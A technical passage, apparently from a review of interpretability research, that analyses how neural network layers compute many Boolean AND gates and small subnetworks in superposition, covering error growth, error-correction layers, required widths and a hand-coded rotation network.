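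For universal AND, a simpler remedy is to raise the threshold above 1/2. This works because interference in this layer can only raise a readout, and a gate that should be on always reads at least 1. With a threshold of 0.9, the original layer (p = 0.05) makes fewer than one mistake per 10,000 random inputs. If p is also raised to about 0.23, about 2,800 neurons are enough to get all 499,500 gates right on every allowed input, compared with 18,000 for rounding at 1/2.

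In the narrower layer, the mean near-miss readout is 0.46, so the readouts are separable but far from accurate, and each must be rounded before another layer can safely use it. With a threshold of 0.9, noise that lowers a true gate's readout by more than 0.1 also causes an error. Superposed inputs produce such noise, while inputs that have their own coordinates do not.

### Inputs that arrive in superposition

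Suppose each feature k is now represented by a random unit vector φₖ in a d-dimensional input. The dot product of two such vectors has mean 0 and variance about 1/d, so when s features are active, interference from the others gives one feature's readout a noise variance of about s/d. This is usually harmless, since for s = 3 and d = 1,000 the standard deviation is about 0.05.

The trouble comes from adding many readouts together. A neuron in the AND layer connects to about pm features, and it has to sum the readouts of all of them, because it has no way to know which ones are active. Inactive features contribute nothing but noise. The variances add, which gives

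pm × s/d = pms/d.

If the 1,000 features of the example are encoded in only 500 dimensions, each neuron sums 50 readouts and the noise variance is 50 × 3/500 = 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.55. For comparison, the neuron's input differs by 1 between one active feature and two. Averaging over the readout neurons does not fully remove the error, because ReLU passes positive noise and cuts off negative noise. A neuron whose input would be exactly 0 without noise has a mean output of about 0.22.

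In the theorem for superposed inputs, Hänni and colleagues give the input and the layer the same width d. With their choice of p = log²m / √d, the noise variance is

s m log²m / d^(3/2).

For the noise variance to stay small as m grows, d^(3/2) must grow faster than m, so d must be at least of order m^(2/3), apart from logarithms. The paper's abstract gives this width, but Theorem 2 gives √m, and its proof sketch doesn't show the step that produces √m. At d = √m, the noise variance would be about s m^(1/4) log²m, which grows without limit, so the arithmetic supports m^(2/3) for this construction. The later results on error correction and deep circuits also use the exponent 2/3.

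The logarithms again matter at realistic sizes. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000. But with s = 3 and p at its lower limit of √(2 log m / d), keeping the standard deviation of the noise to 0.3 takes about 310,000 dimensions. Keeping it to 0.1 takes about 1.4 million, more than one per feature, so superposing the inputs would be pointless.

Hänni and colleagues also describe a layer that avoids the sums. Its neurons apply random Gaussian weights directly to the superposed input, without first reading out individual features, so each neuron effectively has a random weight for every feature. To read k AND l, the builder adds the activations of neurons whose weights for k and l have the same sign and subtracts those of the rest. If both features are active, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the total is positive on average.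 If at most one is active, the two groups balance on average.

For inputs of nearly constant length, the error is of order √(s/d), plus terms that depend on how much the feature directions overlap. If the lengths vary, two additional layers can equalise them. The number of features can then be any fixed power of d, so the m^(2/3) requirement comes from connecting each neuron to a selected set of features, not from computing universal AND. The drawback of avoiding this requirement is that every neuron takes part in the readout of every gate.

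### Few errors on average, or none on most inputs

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate exact constants for a simpler arrangement, in which each gate reads the superposed vector directly. They give every feature a random Gaussian direction of length about 1 and activate exactly s features, chosen at random independently of the directions. The superposed vector is the sum of the active directions. Each pair of features has its own gate, which adds their two readouts and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Without noise the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 3/2.

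The d in their results is the width of the stored vector. It excludes the output units, one per gate, which number nearly 50 million for 10,000 features. Their thresholds therefore measure the number of dimensions needed to keep all the gates readable, but don't show whether a few neurons can compute many gates.

A layer's error can be judged by two standards. The first requires the expected number of wrong outputs to approach 0 as the problem grows, and the second requires the probability that every output is right to approach 1. Any layer that meets the first also meets the second, but the reverse can fail because gates share readouts. If one active feature has an unusually high readout, it raises the sum for every gate that pairs it with an inactive feature. Errors therefore occur in large batches on rare inputs, which can keep the expected number of errors from approaching 0 even when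 nearly all other inputs produce none.

A short calculation shows where the two standards part. The noise in a single readout has a standard deviation of about √(s/d). In units of that size, the largest noise among the s active features is about

λ₁ = √(2 log s),

and the largest among the m − s inactive ones is about

λ₀ = √(2 log(m − s)).

The worst near miss combines the two, with total noise (λ₁ + λ₀)√(s/d). With a threshold of 3/2, the noise must stay below 1/2, so d must exceed 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)².

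An expected count ignores the fact that gates share noise values. It treats each of the s(m − s) near-miss gates as if it had its own two independent values, and the largest sum among those pairs is about √2 √(λ₁² + λ₀²). This is never less than λ₁ + λ₀, so the required width is at least as large as it would be with sharing. Plotted as points, the independent pairs fill a disc and the shared pairs fill a rectangle, so Li and colleagues call the two geometries the ball and the box.

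Raising the threshold helps under both standards because near misses include an inactive feature, and the most extreme noise is larger among the many inactive features than among the few active ones. At worst, noise raises the sum for a near miss above 1 by about (λ₁ + λ₀)√(s/d) and lowers the sum for a gate that should be on below 2 by about 2λ₁√(s/d). For all outputs to be right, these two errors must add up to less than 1, so d must exceed s(3λ₁ + λ₀)². The table gives the four widths, using natural logarithms.

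| Standard and threshold | Width | s = 10, m = 10,000 | Limit when log s is negligible next to log m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors vanish, threshold 3/2 | 8s(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 1,840 | 16 s log m |
| All outputs right, threshold 3/2 | 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 1,660 | 8 s log m |
| Expected errors vanish, best threshold | 2s(√2 λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 1,230 | 4 s log m |
| All outputs right, best threshold | s(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 1,150 | 2 s log m |

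The limits in the last column are accurate only when log s is negligible compared with log m. For s = 10 and m = 10,000, log s is a quarter of log m, and the limit 2 s log m gives 184 dimensions while the full formula gives 1,150. The largest limit is eight times the smallest, but the largest width from the full formulas is only 1.6 times the smallest. If log s and log m are nearly equal, all four widths are about 32 s log s.

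In the example, raising the threshold from 3/2 to about 1.6, the best value for getting every output right, reduces the required width from 1,660 to 1,150. In the limit, a layer that can handle m features with the best threshold can handle only about m^(1/4) features at the same width with a threshold of 3/2.

Computing AND directly also needs a wider layer than recovering the features. The corresponding width for recovering every feature with a threshold is s(λ₁ + λ₀)², or about 410 dimensions in the example, so a decoder that first rounds each feature and then applies exact ANDs would need little more than a third of the width needed to compute AND directly. This advantage disappears as log s becomes negligible next to log m.

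### What the simulations found

All four formulas are first-order results for large s and large m/s, so they may be less accurate with only ten active features. They also give the middle of a transition, where a layer is still far from reliable. Li and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated inputs with s = 1,024 and m = 1,024⁴, about a trillion features. They did not need to build the trillion directions, because the outcome depends only on the readouts of the active features and a few extreme readouts among the inactive ones, which they could sample exactly.

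At the refined estimate of the threshold width, 273,387 dimensions, every output was right on about 15% of the 4,096 simulated draws. At 1.35 times that width, the shifted threshold got every output right on 3,984 draws, compared with 3,912 for the threshold that minimizes the expected number of errors and only 2 for a threshold of 3/2. The theory predicts that 99% reliability takes 1.54 times the central width at s = 1,024 and 2.20 times at s = 64. With ten active features, a builder should probably allow well over twice the 1,150 dimensions.

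Tests on OR, three-input AND and the majority of three gave similar results. The success rate was at most 3.8% at 0.9 times the predicted width and between 83% and 98% at 1.2 times.

The gap between the two standards was largest in a deliberately unrealistic case with a threshold of 3/2 and m = 1,024⁶⁴, more features than any network has. At 1.5 times the width needed for all outputs to be right, the simulation found no errors in 4,096 draws, although the exact expected number per draw was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. A milder form of the problem appears with a trillion features. At 369,072 dimensions, the simulated draws averaged 0.063 errors, with a standard error of 0.011, whereas the exact expectation was 0.327. The sample had missed the rare inputs that account for most of the errors, and the standard error did not indicate that they were missing. Simulation is therefore a good way to estimate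 how often every output is right, but a bad way to estimate the expected number of errors.

Because all gates use the same threshold, checking them on one input takes only three comparisons. Every gate is right if the sum of the two smallest active readouts is above the threshold, and neither the sum of the largest active and largest inactive readouts nor the sum of the two largest inactive readouts is. This check works for any set of directions, including ones that a network has learned.

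### Typical inputs and worst inputs

Both of these standards concern random inputs. A weaker standard requires only that the proportion of wrong outputs be small, and Li and colleagues show that a network can meet it when d is large compared with s, however many features there are. This standard is of little use to a builder. In the simulated case with 273,387 dimensions, the expected proportion of wrong outputs was about 7 × 10⁻²², yet about 85% of draws had at least one wrong output.

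The ε rule of Hänni and colleagues is much stronger because it covers every allowed input. Someone who knows the directions can pick s − 1 features whose interference on one gate all has the same sign, so the total grows in proportion to s instead of √s. For the threshold of 3/2, Li and colleagues prove that correctness on every input takes a width of order s² log m. They do not give the constant, but the extra factor of s means that a layer sized for random inputs will fail this standard once s is large. Shi and colleagues report a similar result for storage: a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features.

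Linsefors and Bushnaq likewise separate typical from worst-case error when they pack N small networks into a large one. In their estimates, controlling the worst case takes a width about √(s log N) times as large, where s is the number of small networks active at once. (Most of the error in their setting builds up across layers.)

The stored vector may also contain features that none of the gates use. Li and colleagues show that random extra features multiply the required width by the ratio of all active features to those the gates use, and leave the logarithms unchanged. If the gates use only a quarter of the active features, the width quadruples, from 1,150 to 4,600 in the example. The best threshold also changes, so the builder has to recalculate it from the total activity.

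These widths all assume random directions. For a threshold of 3/2, the condition for the expected number of errors to go to zero also holds if the directions' entries are random signs instead of Gaussian numbers. It is an open question whether the width needed for all outputs to be right also holds for random signs. Neither result covers directions a network has learned, which may overlap less than random ones.

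## Chaining layers into deeper circuits

The width of a single layer grows exponentially with the depth of the circuit it computes, so a builder who wants a deep circuit has to feed the results of one layer into another. Each readout is a weighted sum, so the builder can multiply its weights into the next layer's input weights without adding any neurons. But without neurons in between to round the readouts, the next layer receives their errors along with the bits. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* does not cover how these errors spread. Hänni and colleagues took up the problem later in 2024.

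### How errors build up

The one-neuron AND can double the error in its inputs. An error of 0.01 could therefore reach 0.64 after six layers, which is too large to round away. Shared neurons make this much worse, because each one sums the readouts of many features, most of them inactive.

The layer in the running example has 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons, p = 0.05 and three active features. If a second layer of the same design takes all 499,500 gates as inputs, each of its neurons sums about 25,000 readouts. Nearly all of these gates are off, but interference raises their readouts slightly above 0, and on average the errors add up to about 200. The neuron has to distinguish one active input from two. A bias can't cancel the error, because the total varies by about 20 from one network input to the next.

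Computing every pair at every layer would also break the sparsity assumption. Six active features switch on 15 pairs, and those switch on 105 pairs of pairs. Hänni and colleagues therefore consider circuits with about m gates in each layer, where each gate takes at most two inputs from the previous layer. They allow only circuit inputs that have at most s active features and switch on at most s gates in every layer. Building such a circuit in superposition requires a layer that computes a chosen list of gates and a way to remove errors between layers.

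### Why separable features are not enough

Removing errors by rounding requires a gap between the readouts of active and inactive features. Linear separability doesn't guarantee one, as Hänni and colleagues illustrate with inputs (x, y) from the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The first feature is active when x > 0 and the second when y > 0, so a straight line separates each feature's active inputs from its inactive ones. But two points on opposite sides of a line can be arbitrarily close, while the feature is 0 at one and 1 at the other. The output of a given ReLU layer can change only so steeply, so the layer can't turn an arbitrarily small difference into a fixed one. Therefore, for any ε < 1/2, no readout of such a layer can stay within ε of the two features' AND on every input.

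They go further and conclude that no layer can make the AND of these two features even separable. This is wrong for the example they give. Three neurons are enough to compute the smaller of the two coordinates,

min(x, y) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y),

and it is positive exactly when both features are active.

The theorem holds with a small change, in which the second feature is active when y ≥ 0, so that it includes its boundary line while the first feature does not. Suppose the AND were separable. Both features are active at (1, 0), but the second is inactive just below it, so by continuity the readout at (1, 0) can't be higher than at any other point where the AND is on. The first feature is inactive at (0, 1), but both are active just to the right, so by continuity the readout at (0, 1) can't be lower than at (1, 0). This contradicts separability, because the AND is off at (0, 1)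 and on at (1, 0). The argument applies to every continuous function, so more neurons or layers would not help.

Under the ε rule, active and inactive readouts are at least 1 − 2ε apart, and a later layer can use that gap to round them.

### A layer for a chosen list of gates

For targeted AND, Hänni and colleagues give each chosen pair its own random set of neurons. The recipe for the simplest case, where no feature belongs to more than a few pairs, is as follows:

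1. For each pair on the list, draw a random set of about √(d/s) neurons.
2. Connect both features of the pair to every neuron in the set, with a weight of +1 or −1. Choose the signs at random, independently for each feature and neuron.
3. Add the weights of all the pairs together in one matrix, and set every bias to −1.
4. To read a gate, average the activations of the neurons in its set where both features have weight +1. This is about a quarter of the set.

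The neurons in step 4 compute the one-neuron AND of their pair, plus interference from any other active features that connect to them. This interference is as likely to lower a neuron's input as to raise it, whereas in the universal AND layer it could only raise it. Errors therefore partly cancel when a neuron adds up many readouts.

For example, let d = 10,000 and s = 4, and take 100,000 features that each belong to two of 100,000 chosen pairs. Each pair gets 50 neurons, about 12 of which form its readout, and each neuron is shared by 500 pairs. A feature connects to about 100 neurons, or 1% of the layer. In a near miss with three stray features, each readout neuron has about a 1.5% chance of receiving a stray +1, so the mean readout is about 0.015. In about one near miss in six, at least one readout neuron receives a stray +1, and each such hit raises the readout by about 0.08. The layer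 computes ten times as many gates as it has neurons, if its inputs are free of error.

The recipe fails for busy features, which belong to many pairs. A feature in 1,000 pairs, with 50 neurons for each pair, would connect to nearly the whole layer and disturb almost every gate whenever it was active. Hänni and colleagues treat the features as points and the pairs as lines between them, then split this graph into a few simpler graphs, each with its own neurons. Each simpler graph links a group of busier features to a separate group of less busy ones, and each group has a limit on the number of pairs per feature.

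Within one of the graphs, each busy feature gets its own block of neurons, and the sets for all its pairs come from that block. These sets are slightly smaller than before, with about √d/s neurons each. For example, if 20 busy features divide 10,000 neurons into blocks of 500 and s = 3, each pair gets 33 neurons from its block. When a busy feature and one of its partners are active, the partner also connects to about 7% of the neurons of any other gate in the same block. Only half of these connections are positive, so the other gate's readout rises by about 0.03.

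The proof of this step is only a sketch. It relies on the claim that every graph can be split in this way, but doesn't prove it. It also doesn't cover the case of more than about s√d busy features, where the blocks become too small to hold a pair's neurons. This hardly matters for a test network, because the builder can choose a list of pairs without busy features. Such a layer also provides clear ground truth, since every gate has its own list of neurons.

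### Rounding the features between layers

The error correction layer takes in features with errors and outputs the same features, without computing any gates. The output has a new error that is small and does not depend on the old one.

Hänni and colleagues give each feature a random code, which is a list of d entries. Each entry is +1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2 and 0 otherwise, where

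p = 1/√(ds).

A feature's code therefore has about √(d/s) nonzero entries. The layer multiplies each feature's readout by that feature's code, adds the results for all m features, and rounds each entry of the sum to the nearest whole number. Everything before the rounding is linear, so a single weight matrix can compute it.

The rounding uses pairs of ReLUs. The function

step(x) = 3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

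is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays there. Four such steps make a staircase:

round(x) = step(x) + step(x − 1) − step(−x) − step(−x − 1).

The staircase function returns exactly −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 whenever x is within 1/3 of that number. Each entry of the sum adds up a few entries of +1 and −1, so it would be a whole number if the readouts had no error. If the errors shift no entry by more than 1/3, the staircase removes them completely. It uses eight ReLU neurons per entry.

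Two things can go wrong, interference and collision. Interference is the combined error of the approximately mp features whose codes have a nonzero entry at the same position. If each readout has an error of about ε, the total is about ε√(mp) because the signs are random, and rounding fails where the total exceeds 1/3. With d = 10,000, s = 4 and m = 100,000, each code has 50 nonzero entries and each position sums 500 readouts, so the total error before rounding is about 22ε.

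Active features collide when they have nonzero entries at the same position. Two such entries add up to 2, 0 or −2, which the staircase leaves unchanged. Three entries with the same sign add up to 3 or −3, which the staircase cuts to 2 or −2. With four active features, three of them collide at some position on only about one input in 200, and their signs agree in a quarter of those cases.

The new error comes from collisions between two features, which are common and survive the rounding. To read a feature from the output, the builder multiplies the output by the feature's code and divides by the number of nonzero entries. The code of an inactive feature shares about one position with the codes of the four active ones, and each shared position moves the readout up or down by 1/50, so the typical error is 0.02. In general, the typical error is about √(s/d), and Hänni and colleagues add a factor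 of log d to cover the worst cases.

### How many features the chain can carry

For the chain to continue, the error that leaves one layer must be small enough for the next layer to remove. The interference calculation gives the limit on the input error. Since p = 1/√(ds), keeping ε√(mp) small requires ε to be below about

(ds)^(1/4) / √m.

The theorem in the appendix states a stricter limit, d^(1/4) / (√m s^(1/4)), with s in the denominator. If the output error √(s/d) has to meet this stricter limit, then

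√m < (d/s)^(3/4), or m < (d/s)^(3/2).

With the limit from the proof, the same calculation gives a larger bound, m < d^(3/2)/√s. But each error correction layer follows an AND layer, whose output error is about s/√d because up to about s² gates may be on. Comparing that error with the limit from the proof gives (d/s)^(3/2) again, so this is a reasonable estimate of the capacity. All of these results leave out logarithms.

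Better rounding could not remove the output error, because new error arises as soon as the features are back in d dimensions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a standard argument to show how large it must be. If every readout returns 1 for its own feature, the root-mean-square interference between features is at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1))),

which is close to 1/√d when m is much larger than d. For 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions it is 0.0095, about half the error of the random codes with s = 4. They also point out that a threshold can still recover every bit exactly, although the readouts behind it can't all be exact. Shi and colleagues list decoders that recover the features from a width of only about s log(m/s), but these solve an optimization problem for each input instead of taking fixed weighted sums.

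At realistic sizes, the capacity is much smaller than (d/s)^(3/2), which is 125,000 for d = 10,000 and s = 4. With 100,000 features and an error of 0.02 in each readout, the typical total error at each position is 0.45, more than the 1/3 that the staircase can remove. To get nearly every position right, the typical total error should be about a quarter of that limit, which allows only about 3,500 features. The layer uses 80,000 ReLU neurons to correct them, so giving each feature its own neuron would take far fewer.

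Shorter codes help somewhat. With ten nonzero entries per feature, the same calculation allows about 17,000 features, though a single collision then moves a readout by 0.1. The calculation is also a little pessimistic, because the layer can tolerate a few wrongly rounded positions. Still, in a hand-built network of modest size, this error correction layer is probably useful only as an example of a mechanism that a decomposition method ought to find.

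### The deep-circuit theorem

By alternating AND layers with error correction layers, Hänni and colleagues arrive at their most general result. Take any circuit with m gates per layer and a depth L that grows no faster than some fixed power of m. A network of width about

d = m^(2/3) s²

and depth 2L, again ignoring logarithms, computes the circuit to within ε. This holds for all but a negligible share of the inputs that keep every layer of the circuit sparse. "Negligible" has a technical meaning here, which is that the share falls faster than any fixed power of 1/m. The failures of all the layers together are therefore still negligible, and this is why the circuit can be so deep.

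The theorem is weaker than the ε rule here, because the rule covers every allowed input. When s is constant, another result in the appendix shows that some choice of weights works for all allowed inputs, because there are at most about mˢ of them and randomly drawn weights have a negligible chance of failing on any particular one.

For a million gates per layer and s = 3, the formula gives a width of 90,000. For s = 10 it gives a million, the same as using one neuron per gate. The dependence on s is the least certain part of the theorem. Solving m = (d/s)^(3/2) for the width gives d = s m^(2/3), which has a factor of s instead of s², and the limit from the error correction proof alone would give a factor of s^(1/3).

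Parts of the appendix are still in draft. One section contains the writers' notes to themselves, including a reminder to check whether a bound is correct, and the sentence about splitting graphs gives the number of pieces but breaks off before specifying what kind of graph they are. The exponent 2/3 follows from the short calculation above and does not depend on these passages. The powers of s may be wrong, so it is safer to measure the errors of the finished network.

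### From gates to small networks

An AND gate is a very small neural network, and the same kind of sharing works for larger ones. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel of Apollo Research pack N unrelated small networks into one large network that is too narrow to give each its own neurons. Several neurons of the large network represent each neuron of a small one, and averaging them recovers its activation. At most s of the small networks are active on any input, and the others receive an input of zero.

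They conclude that the large network needs about s times as many parameters as all the small networks combined, up to logarithmic factors. Although a layer can hold more features than it has neurons, in their construction a network can't hold more separate mechanisms than it has parameters. They note that information theory suggests such a limit, because the large network's parameters have to specify everything that the small ones do.

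The construction is also relevant to parameter decomposition, because the large network's weights are a sum of known terms, one for each small network. The Apollo Research post suggests that a suitable optimization procedure might recover these terms. It also proposes a compiler that would generate such networks automatically, to provide a more realistic benchmark for interpretability methods.

However, the error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers. In June 2025, Linsefors and Bushnaq reported in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that errors in the original scheme grow too quickly from one layer to the next. They traced the problem to a leak through the inactive networks:

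1. An active small network shares some neurons with inactive ones, so the readouts of the inactive networks are slightly off zero.
2. The next weight matrix contains the weights of all N small networks, whether or not they are active. Each inactive network multiplies its false reading by its weights and writes the result to the neurons it uses in that layer.
3. Some of those neurons belong to active networks as well, which pick up the result as noise.

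If each small network has c neurons per layer, this multiplies the error by about √(Nc/d) at every layer. The factor is greater than 1 whenever the small networks together have more neurons per layer (Nc) than the large one (d).

Linsefors and Bushnaq stop the leak by requiring every small network to output exactly zero when its input is close to zero. A negative bias can do this because ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. Small errors then can't switch on a neuron that only inactive networks use, so noise passes only through the neurons of active networks. They noticed only when they wrote the code that they also had to reshuffle the assignment of neurons at every layer. Otherwise the same small networks keep sharing neurons, and their errors reinforce one another.

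With these changes, the typical errors are as follows, relative to the size of an active network's activations and leaving out constant factors.

| Layer | Error in inactive small networks | Error in active small networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(sc/d) | √((s − 1)c/d) |
| l = 2 or later | √(sc/d) | √((l − 1)sN) × c/d |

The error in the inactive networks no longer builds up, and the error in the active ones grows only as the square root of the depth. Keeping even the worst errors small limits N to about d²/(s²c²), ignoring logarithms. If the large network only had to store the small networks' variables, not compute with them, N could grow exponentially with d.

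For small networks of fixed size, N can thus grow almost as d², while the number of gates in the deep-circuit theorem grows only as d^(3/2). Much of the difference comes from how the two calculations treat errors. Hänni and colleagues allow for the worst error in every readout at once, and give each feature √(d/s) neurons to keep it small. Linsefors and Bushnaq work mainly with typical errors and use far fewer neurons for each neuron of a small network, so each neuron of the large network adds up fewer noisy readouts.

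The builder of a test network can place the inputs of the first layer so that they cause no error, and the leak through inactive networks appears only in the second layer. A network with one computing layer therefore needs no mechanism to suppress this noise, so it can't test how a decomposition method handles such a mechanism. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest adding noise to the inputs of a one-layer network as an easy substitute for the missing layers.

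### A hand-coded network of rotations

*Rotations in Superposition* implements the scheme in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and hand-written weights. This network contains 557 small networks, each with four neurons per layer. Together, the small networks have 2,228 neurons per layer, a little over twice as many as the large network. Each small network rotates a point in the plane by the same angle in each of five successive steps, with the angle chosen at random for each network.

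A plain rotation would not stop the leak, because it turns a small false input into an equally small false output. The experimenters therefore gave every small network an on-indicator α, a bit that is 1 when the network is active and 0 when it is not. The first coordinate of the rotated point is

ReLU(x cos θ − y sin θ + 2α − 1) − α,

and the second has the same form. When α = 1, adding 1 keeps the ReLU's input from going negative, and subtracting 1 afterwards leaves the plain rotation. When α = 0, the −1 holds the ReLU at zero unless the noise is large.

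The on-indicator needs protection from noise as well. Each layer passes it on through

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5),

which is 0 for α below 0.25 and 1 for α above 0.75. A single ReLU(2α − 1) would also turn 0 into 0 and 1 into 1, but it would double any error in an active on-indicator at every layer. Half of each small network's four neurons therefore do nothing except carry one bit. The experimenters acknowledge that copying the bits forward unchanged would be better for this task, but they wanted to test a general method.

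They also had to change the construction, which originally relied on the weights of different small networks being unrelated. Here all 557 networks handle their on-indicators in the same way, so without a correction, the interference from these shared weights would add up in one direction. They split each weight matrix into the average over all small networks and the remainder, and embedded the average separately, with small negative weights that cancel the interference on average.

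The baseline for the error in the rotated point is the error from always guessing the mean, which is 1. The tests covered all 557 cases with one small network active and 55,700 random combinations with two or three active.

| Small networks active | Rotations for which the average error beats guessing | Rotations for which every small network beats guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 4 of 5 | first 2 |
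| 2 | first 3 | first only |
| 3 | first 3 | none |

Beating a guess is a low standard, but the third column shows that with three small networks active, at least one of the 557 small networks failed to meet it after a single rotation.

The error formulas were accurate while the errors were small, then increasingly underestimated them. According to the formulas, the mean squared error should grow in proportion to depth, but in the experiment it grew faster. The experimenters think noise pushed the on-indicators of some inactive networks above 0.25, so those networks began to switch on. They think this opened more neurons to noise and switched on further networks, a cascade they call a seizure.

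The size of the embedding explains why two active networks are so much worse than one. Each neuron of a small network has only six neurons in the large one, so a single active network can raise an inactive on-indicator by up to 1/6 in the first layer, below the threshold of 0.25. Two active networks can raise it by 1/3. Any two small networks have about a 13% chance of sharing a neuron, so with two active, about ten of the others overlap with both and may cross the threshold at once.

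The on-indicators also cause most of the direct interference between active networks. Their weights, which all the small networks share, account for eight ninths of it in the formula for the error in the rotated point, and the rotations account for the other ninth. More small networks might therefore fit into the same width if the task did not need such a strong common signal.

One of the experimenters later said that the scheme works when N(c/d)² is below about 0.004. For c = 4 and d = 1,000, that allows 250 small networks, the same number that fit without sharing neurons. If the rule also holds for wider networks, 10,000 neurons could carry 25,000 small networks, ten times as many as without sharing. The test therefore supports the error calculation, but the network was too small to show much benefit from superposition.

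The experimenters did not add error correction layers. These layers would make the network deeper, and they rely on rounding, which works only for values from a fixed list. Rounding would work for the on-indicators, but a rotated point can lie anywhere on a circle, so its angle would have to be restricted to fixed steps. Another option is to avoid errors altogether, as Adler and Shavit do for Boolean functions and *block structured computation in superposition* does for small networks when exactly one of them is active.

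## Exact constructions and the least width that can work

Adler and Shavit remove all errors by rounding the activations to exact zeros and ones after each layer of gates. Their network computes any list of m′ ANDs with a width of order √m′ log m′. They prove that no design can be much narrower if it must work for every such list.

The activations in these constructions are exact. Each feature has a random code of about log m′ neurons, which have the value 1 when the feature is active. The readout of a feature is the average over its code. An inactive feature usually reads 0, but it reads a small positive number if its code shares a neuron or two with the code of an active feature. Because the activations contain no error, a threshold still recovers every bit, and no error carries over to the next layer.

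### Sorting the features by how many gates they belong to

Each weight matrix in the network is the product of two larger matrices. The first maps the d activations to a readout for every feature or gate, and the second writes those readouts back to d neurons. The builder multiplies the two matrices in advance, so the network never computes the readouts themselves when it runs.

The construction then goes as follows:

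1. Count the gates that each feature belongs to. A feature is light if it belongs to at most m′^(1/4) gates and heavy if it belongs to more.
2. Split the list into gates with two light features, gates with two heavy features and mixed gates. Give each group its own neurons.
3. For each gate with two light features, draw a random set of about log m′ neurons, called its channel. Connect both features to every neuron in the channel with weight 1.
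4. For the gates with two heavy features, give each feature a single code that it uses for all its gates. The code includes each neuron with probability m′^(−1/4). The neurons that two codes share serve as the readout neurons of the gate, as in the universal AND layer.
5. Apply a bias of −1 and a ReLU, then average over each gate's neurons.
6. Write the averages into fresh random codes, one per gate, and round every entry to 0 or 1.

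With 10,000 gates, the boundary between light and heavy features is ten gates. If the unstated constant in the width is 1, the layer has about 920 neurons and each channel has about nine. A feature in ten gates connects to about 90 neurons, a tenth of the layer. A heavy feature's code also uses about 90 neurons, however many gates the feature belongs to. Separate channels therefore use fewer connections than a common code for features in fewer than ten gates, but they would gradually fill the layer as a feature's number of gates grew.

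A common code for every feature would not work either, because each neuron would connect to a tenth of all the features and add up the interference in their readouts. At most 2,000 features can be heavy here, since each heavy feature takes more than ten of the 20,000 places in the gates, but up to 20,000 can be light.

The mixed gates are the hardest. If the heavy feature belongs to at most √m′ gates, its light partners connect to a random subset of the neurons in the heavy feature's code. A feature in more than √m′ gates has too many partners for this method, so Adler and Shavit treat these "super heavy" features separately. At most √m′ of them appear in mixed gates, so each can have its own input coordinates, and each connects to a fixed fraction of the layer.

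Two active super heavy features would switch on so many neurons that many mixed gates would wrongly output 1. One extra neuron prevents this. It has weight 1 from every super heavy feature and a bias of −1, so it fires only when two of them are active, and its large negative output weight then turns off all the mixed gates. If at most two features can be active at once, the mixed gates should be off in this case, because each needs an active light feature.

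### Rounding and checking

The rounding takes two ReLU layers:

y = ReLU(x − 1/4), then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

The result is exactly 0 when x is at most 1/4 and exactly 1 when x is at least 3/4. Computing it takes two neurons per entry, compared with eight for the staircase function in the approximate error correction layer.

The bias of −1 in step 5 leaves no margin for noise. A neuron that connects to one active feature is at 0 before the ReLU, so stray positive input from other readouts passes through, although the proof treats it as removed. Changing the bias to −5/4 fixes this. It blocks stray input up to 1/4, and the neurons of an active gate still reach at least 3/4, which the rounding restores to 1.

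The builder draws the codes at random, runs the layer on every allowed input, and draws again if any output is wrong. With 1,000 features and at most two active, there are only 499,500 pairs to try. The builder can check each later layer in the same way, so errors cannot accumulate, whatever the depth. The deep-circuit theorem of Hänni and colleagues also allows great depth, but under it the network may fail on a negligible share of inputs.

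The proofs leave the constant in the width open, and it matters at realistic sizes. Let d = K√m′ log m′, with natural logarithms and with log m′ neurons in every code and channel. A neuron for light gates connects to about 2m′ log m′ / d features. When two features are active, the average readout of an inactive one is about 2 log m′ / d. The stray input to the neuron therefore averages

4m′ log²m′ / d² = 4/K².

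At K = 4, the average alone is 1/4, so K has to be larger. At K = 10 it is 0.04, and the width is about 9,200 neurons for 10,000 gates, hardly fewer than one per gate. For a million gates it is 138,000, which is a real saving. Getting every input right will take more neurons than this, since some inputs are much worse than average. (If the inputs have their own coordinates, this source of noise is absent from the first layer.)

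### When more than two features are active

Under the assumption of two active features, at most one gate is on, because two features form only one pair. A second layer of ANDs would therefore never have two active inputs, and all its outputs would be 0. The network can still pass features on or rearrange them, but a useful chain of ANDs needs at least three active features. If A, B and C are active, for example, A AND B and B AND C are both on, and a gate in the next layer can combine them.

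To handle more active features, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network and group them in pairs. They randomly assign each feature to one copy in each pair. A copy computes only the gates whose features are both assigned to it, and it shuts down if more than two of its features are active. The full network then adds up the copies' results for each gate and caps the total at 1.

This works only if every pair of active features shares at least one copy with no other active feature. If s features are active, the chance that a given pair does so in any given two copies is 1/2^(s−1). Covering every possible combination takes on the order of s 2ˢ log m copies, and the width grows by that factor.

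For universal AND with 1,000 features and s = 3, about 70 pairs of copies, or 140 copies in total, are enough to bring the expected number of uncovered combinations below one. Each copy has about a quarter of the gates and needs about half the original width, so the network becomes about 70 times as wide. With s = 10, this takes about 59,000 copies.

A builder can probably avoid this by choosing the list of gates carefully. Only the neuron that shuts down the mixed gates requires s = 2, and most of the other parts work for any fixed s. If no feature belongs to more than √m′ gates, that neuron is unnecessary. The constant in the width will still grow with s.

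The same method extends to ANDs of k features by using a tree of pairwise ANDs with about log k levels. Such a gate can turn on only if inputs may have at least k active features, so the exponential overhead also limits k to about log m′.

### A lower bound from counting

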